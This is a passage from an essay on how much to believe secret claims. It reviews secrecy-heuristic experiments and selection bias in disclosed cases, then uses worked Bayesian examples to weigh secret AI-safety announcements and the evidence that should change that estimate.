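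In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) ran three experiments, giving people the same information but varying which parts they called secret. A press account, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), describes the first two.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 97 Americans online and asked them to play a State Department adviser. Each participant read one good and one bad fact about each of four foreign politicians, for instance that one had handled a border dispute well but seemed to be a crook. The researchers told some participants that the bad facts were classified and the good ones public, and told the others the reverse. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the United States should support each politician. The average rating was 2.53 when the bad facts were classified and 3.01 when the good ones were, a gap of about an eighth of the scale.

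In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real government papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. Each student saw a stamp on only one of the papers, marking it as once secret. Students rated the council's paper 8 out of 11 for quality with the stamp and 6.89 without it. Across both papers, the averages were 7.46 with the stamp and 6.93 without (Richey 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*). If the two groups of students were the same size, the State Department's paper must have scored about 6.9 with the stamp and 7.0 without, so the stamp raised only the council paper's score.

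Schneier (2013), in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, quotes the researchers' description of their third experiment, in which participants read a real 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate than those who thought it had always been public. They also judged the council's decisions to be wiser.

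Later studies disagree. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*. In a 2019 study, Tore Pedersen and Pia Therese Jansen found that students and intelligence professionals both gave secret information more weight, though not on simpler problems. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, found no such effect when they varied only the secrecy label, but their samples of analysts were small. The effect is probably real in some settings, though modest.

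It is less clear that the effect is a mistake. In The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers said that people inflate the value of secret information simply because it is secret. Dick Heuer, who wrote a well-known CIA book on how analysts go wrong, objected in the comments on Richey's article that to call the preference a bias, you would have to show that unclassified information is more likely to be correct. Commenters on Schneier's post gave reasons why unclassified information might be less likely to be correct. Officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read what they write, and the author of a secret paper can use all the public sources as well as secret ones.

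Those are fair points about secret documents, and they may justify some extra trust in a leaked memo, but they don't justify the same trust in a company's announcement of a secret result. The participants in the experiments could read the papers, which officials had written for one another. The company is writing for the public and doesn't show its evidence.

Professionals also seem to favor secret information. In *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, published in the CIA's journal, Mercado (2005) complained that too many policymakers and intelligence officers assume covertly acquired information is better, when open sources often equal or surpass it. National Intelligence University (2023) describes a similar preference across American intelligence agencies, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. History News Network's *The Strange Politics of 'Classified' Information*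 quotes a federal commission's remark that in a culture of secrecy, "that which is not secret is easily disregarded or dismissed". Officials who want people to read their work therefore have a reason to classify it.

*Secrecy's End* (Hathaway, 2021) cites a congressman's statement that various estimates put the share of classified material that is not properly labelled at 50 to 90 percent. A range that wide suggests nobody has measured it well. But if even the lower figure is close, a secrecy stamp is weak evidence of the quality of the material.

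Other labels can lower trust. Van Gerwen and colleagues gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and attributed the final recommendations to either a human expert or an AI. The students tended to disagree with the recommendations attributed to the AI, although they didn't think it was more biased. Someone who hears that an AI model has made a secret discovery might therefore start out too sceptical instead of too trusting.

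### Which cases outsiders get to see

A reasonable starting point for the discount would be the base rate, the share of similar claims that turned out to be true. That share is hard to estimate from the claims that have been revealed, because they are not a random sample of all secret claims.

Suppose a government runs 100 secret projects, of which 40 work. It later releases the files on half of the successes and a tenth of the failures. Outsiders then see 20 successes and 6 failures, and conclude that 77% of secret projects work. If the government instead releases nothing, and critics and courts expose a tenth of the successes and half of the failures, outsiders see 4 successes and 30 failures, and conclude that only 12% work.

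| | Work | Don't work | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 projects | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Released by the government | 20 | 6 | 77% |
| Exposed by critics and courts | 4 | 30 | 12% |
| Both routes together | 24 | 36 | 40% |

The last row assumes that no project becomes public by both routes. It matches the true rate only because, in this invented example, successes and failures have the same overall chance of becoming public, 60%. With real projects, the two biases would cancel only by luck.

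Someone who knew how selective each route was could correct for it. In the example, the government is five times as likely to release a success as a failure. Dividing the visible odds of 20 to 6 by five gives 4 to 6, which is the true success rate of 40%. But outsiders usually have to guess this ratio, and the answer depends heavily on the guess. If they assumed the government was equally likely to release successes and failures, they would conclude from the same 26 files that 77% of its projects worked. If they assumed it was ten times as likely to release a success, they would conclude that only 25% did.

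Besides the choice of cases, the way results are described can distort the record. In the first study of antidepressant trials, selective publication alone would have raised the share of successes from 51% to 73% (37 of 51). The published share was 94% because some papers presented failed or doubtful trials as positive. Those papers would have misled even an outsider who had corrected perfectly for missing trials.

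### Turning a claim into a probability

The usual way to update a belief on new evidence is *Bayes' rule*, which is simplest with odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7. For a secret claim, the rule is:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if it is true ÷ chance of the claim if it is false)

Suppose 1,000 research groups are working on a problem and 30% have solved it. Of those that have, 90% announce it but keep the details secret. Of those that haven't, 60% announce that they have, because they are mistaken or bluffing. That makes 270 true announcements and 420 false ones, so an announcement has a 39% chance of being true. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Multiplying the initial odds of 3/7 by the ratio of the announcement rates (0.9/0.6 = 1.5) gives odds of about 0.64, or a probability of 39%.

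The announcement raised the probability by only nine points, because groups without a result were nearly as likely to announce one as groups that had one. Knowing that a group is sincere wouldn't raise it much further if most false announcements came from honest mistakes.

Now suppose a panel of outside experts privately examines each announced result, and passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. It passes 243 true claims and 84 false ones, so a claim that passes has a 74% chance of being true. If the groups had instead published everything, and open testing passed 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, that chance would be about 92%. Without either check, it is 39%. In this example the discount for secrecy is 53 percentage points (92 minus 39), and the panel recovers 35 of them without making anything public.

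The panel is this useful only if it can catch mistakes that the group missed. If it mostly rereads the group's own tests, it might pass 60% of the false claims, and its approval would raise the probability from 39% to 49%. The Skipjack panel was better able to catch such mistakes because it had studied the whole design.

The starting probability matters as much as the panel:

| Before the claim | After the claim | After the panel approves |
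|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 43% |
| 30% | 39% | 74% |
| 60% | 69% | 91% |

People who disagree about a secret claim often disagree about the starting estimate in the first column. A reader who compares a secret cipher with other commercial ciphers will start far lower than one who compares it with the work of a large intelligence agency. Neither comparison is obviously right for a new AI laboratory, so it helps to try several starting estimates and see whether the conclusion changes.

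### Taking a claim apart

A single probability also obscures that most announcements contain several claims. Suppose an AI company says it has a secret training method that stops its models from deceiving people, and that this will keep much more capable models honest. For this to be true, a method with some real effect has to exist, the effect has to be as strong as the company says, and the method has to be useful for the more capable models.

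A reader might put the chance that the method exists at 0.9, since companies seldom make up a method entirely. If it exists, the chance that it is as strong as described might be 0.5. If it is that strong, the chance that it will work on more capable models might be 0.4. Multiplying these gives an 18% chance that the whole announcement is right, even though the company almost certainly has a method.

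It is easy to let confidence in the first part spill over into the others, as Teller did with Livermore's X-ray laser.

The 18% is the chance that the full announcement is true. The chance that the method is useful is a little higher, because it might be weaker than the company said and still help. If a weaker method has a 10% chance of helping, that adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5 percentage points, for a total of 22.5%.

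A sceptic can abuse this procedure by splitting a claim into more and more conditions. If seven conditions each seem 90% likely, multiplying their probabilities gives 48%. But each probability should assume that the earlier conditions hold, and a research team that has been right about six difficult things probably has a better than 90% chance of being right about the seventh.

### The case for a heavy discount

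Undisclosed AI safety research has no outside critics, and computer security has decades of experience with the effects of that kind of secrecy. Hall and colleagues compare the two fields and argue that open scrutiny finds weaknesses in a design and teaches other designers what to avoid. They point out that security researchers describe what a system does not protect against as carefully as what it does protect against, because real systems are too complex to analyse completely. AI systems are also too complex for complete analysis, and researchers can often study them only by giving them inputs and observing the outputs. When a safety method is secret, outsiders usually don't know which attacks or situations its developers left out, so they can't tell exactly what the developers are claiming.

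Critics can find mistakes quickly when they can see the work. Nelson and colleagues published a mistaken attack on HAWK, and the claim stood for five days. Inside a company, the people best able to find a mistake may have helped make it, or may work for someone who did.

Developers also have a stake in a good result, which makes false claims more likely. If 80% of groups without a working method would announce one anyway, compared with 90% of those that have one, an announcement should raise a reader's confidence that the method works from 30% to only about 33%. This can happen without anyone lying, because hopeful researchers may stop checking once they get the answer they want.

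The most serious problem is that nobody has a settled test for success. A team that wants to know whether a model is honest, for example, can't check its answer the way a team that has attacked a cipher can check its result on a random key. Suppose that, after this check, only 1% of honest teams with a failed attack would still think it had worked. With the same 30% starting point and 90% of the true results announced, an honest team's announcement is then about 97% likely to be true.

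A weak test becomes much weaker when a team can use it repeatedly. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that tries 20 such methods has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the team announces only a method that passed, outsiders don't hear about the failures. A published paper can have the same fault, but readers can run its method again on fresh tests.

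### The case against

The best argument against a heavy discount is that people may withhold sound results because publishing them could cause harm. Withholding for that reason is no evidence that a result is wrong. It could even count slightly in the result's favour, since a useless idea is less likely to be dangerous. But a group that wrongly believes it has made a powerful discovery will be just as likely to withhold it, so this effect is probably small.

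This argument is a reason not to treat secrecy as a sign of guilt, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence. In the example of the 1,000 groups, an announced result still has a 39% chance of being true even if every group had an excellent reason for secrecy, because outsiders can't separate the 270 true announcements from the 420 false ones.

A group's track record can replace some of that evidence. If many of its secret claims were later opened and held up, its next one deserves a higher starting probability. This works only if the group didn't choose which claims to open. Suppose it made 20 claims and chose to open eight, all of which were correct. Its true record could be anything from 40% (if the other 12 were wrong) to 100%. A public list of sealed commitments narrows this range if the group has to open all of them. The earlier claims also have to be of the same kind as the new one,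 since a group that is good at finding flaws in software may be bad at judging whether a model is safe.

A heavy discount could also push researchers to publish dangerous findings for the credit. That risk matters when deciding how to treat researchers, but it doesn't make their hidden results more likely to be right. A donor can think a hidden result is probably wrong and still pay the researcher for being cautious or, better, pay for a confidential review. A donor who raises their estimate to reward good behaviour may end up relying on a safety method that doesn't work.

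Caution rarely requires permanent secrecy. Hall and colleagues note that security researchers usually report a dangerous flaw privately and publish it later. Private reporting still works in AI safety, but deciding when to publish is harder because an insight into how models work can't be fixed like a bug and may stay dangerous for years.

A secret warning can justify action even if it is probably false. Suppose a bank gives an 18% chance to a secret report that attackers can break its encryption. If switching to another method costs $1 million and a break would cost $20 million, the expected loss from doing nothing is $3.6 million, so the bank should switch. But if a secret claim that a safety method works has the same 18% chance of being true, that can justify refusing to rely on the method, because it would probably fail.

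Exxon gained nothing by admitting to danger in its climate forecasts, and some people would believe other companies' warnings more readily for the same reason. That reasoning is less reliable for AI companies, because a company that warns that its model is dangerously capable is also advertising how capable it is.

The arguments for a heavy discount are stronger when the claim is that a method makes AI systems safe. The arguments against are good reasons not to treat secretive researchers as dishonest, but only a complete past record gives an outsider much reason to think the method works. A much smaller discount is reasonable when a group claims only to have found something, especially something easy to check.

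### Evidence that should move the number

A simple way to judge any new evidence with the formula is to ask how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false.

| Evidence | How it could appear even if the claim is false | How far it should move belief |
|---|---|---|
| A confident statement or a secrecy stamp | easily | hardly at all |
| More insiders repeat the claim | they all rely on the same internal test | a little |
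| The claimant spends its own money on the strength of the claim | it is sincere but mistaken | moderately, mainly by making a bluff less likely |
| The claimant opens a sealed statement | it sealed others and never opened them | a lot for the date, little for the truth |
| Outside experts approve after full access | they missed what the developers missed | a lot, if they chose their own tests |
| Hostile outsiders try to break the method and fail | they had too little time or access | more as the effort grows |
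| A separate team gets the same result without help | both teams made the same mistake | a great deal |

Anthropic and OpenAI's early switch to new encryption belongs in the third row, since they may have sincerely overestimated the flaws.

Evidence can also lower the estimate. Suppose 70% of groups with a real result would accept a confidential review, but only 30% of groups without one would. An acceptance would raise the 39% in the example to 60%, before the reviewers had read anything, and a refusal would lower it to 22%. A refusal is weaker evidence if the reviewers work for a competitor or can't keep the material secure, because groups with real results would refuse too.

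Continued silence should also lower the estimate, by an amount that depends on how likely the group is to publish a real result. If a safety group with a real result has a 30% chance of publishing it in any given year, and a group without one never publishes, five years of silence would lower the 39% to about 10%. MIRI's promised paper on tiling agents is roughly in this position. For an intelligence agency, with perhaps a 2% chance of publishing each year, the same five years would lower it only to 37%. GCHQ, for example, waited 27 years before it released Ellis's proof.
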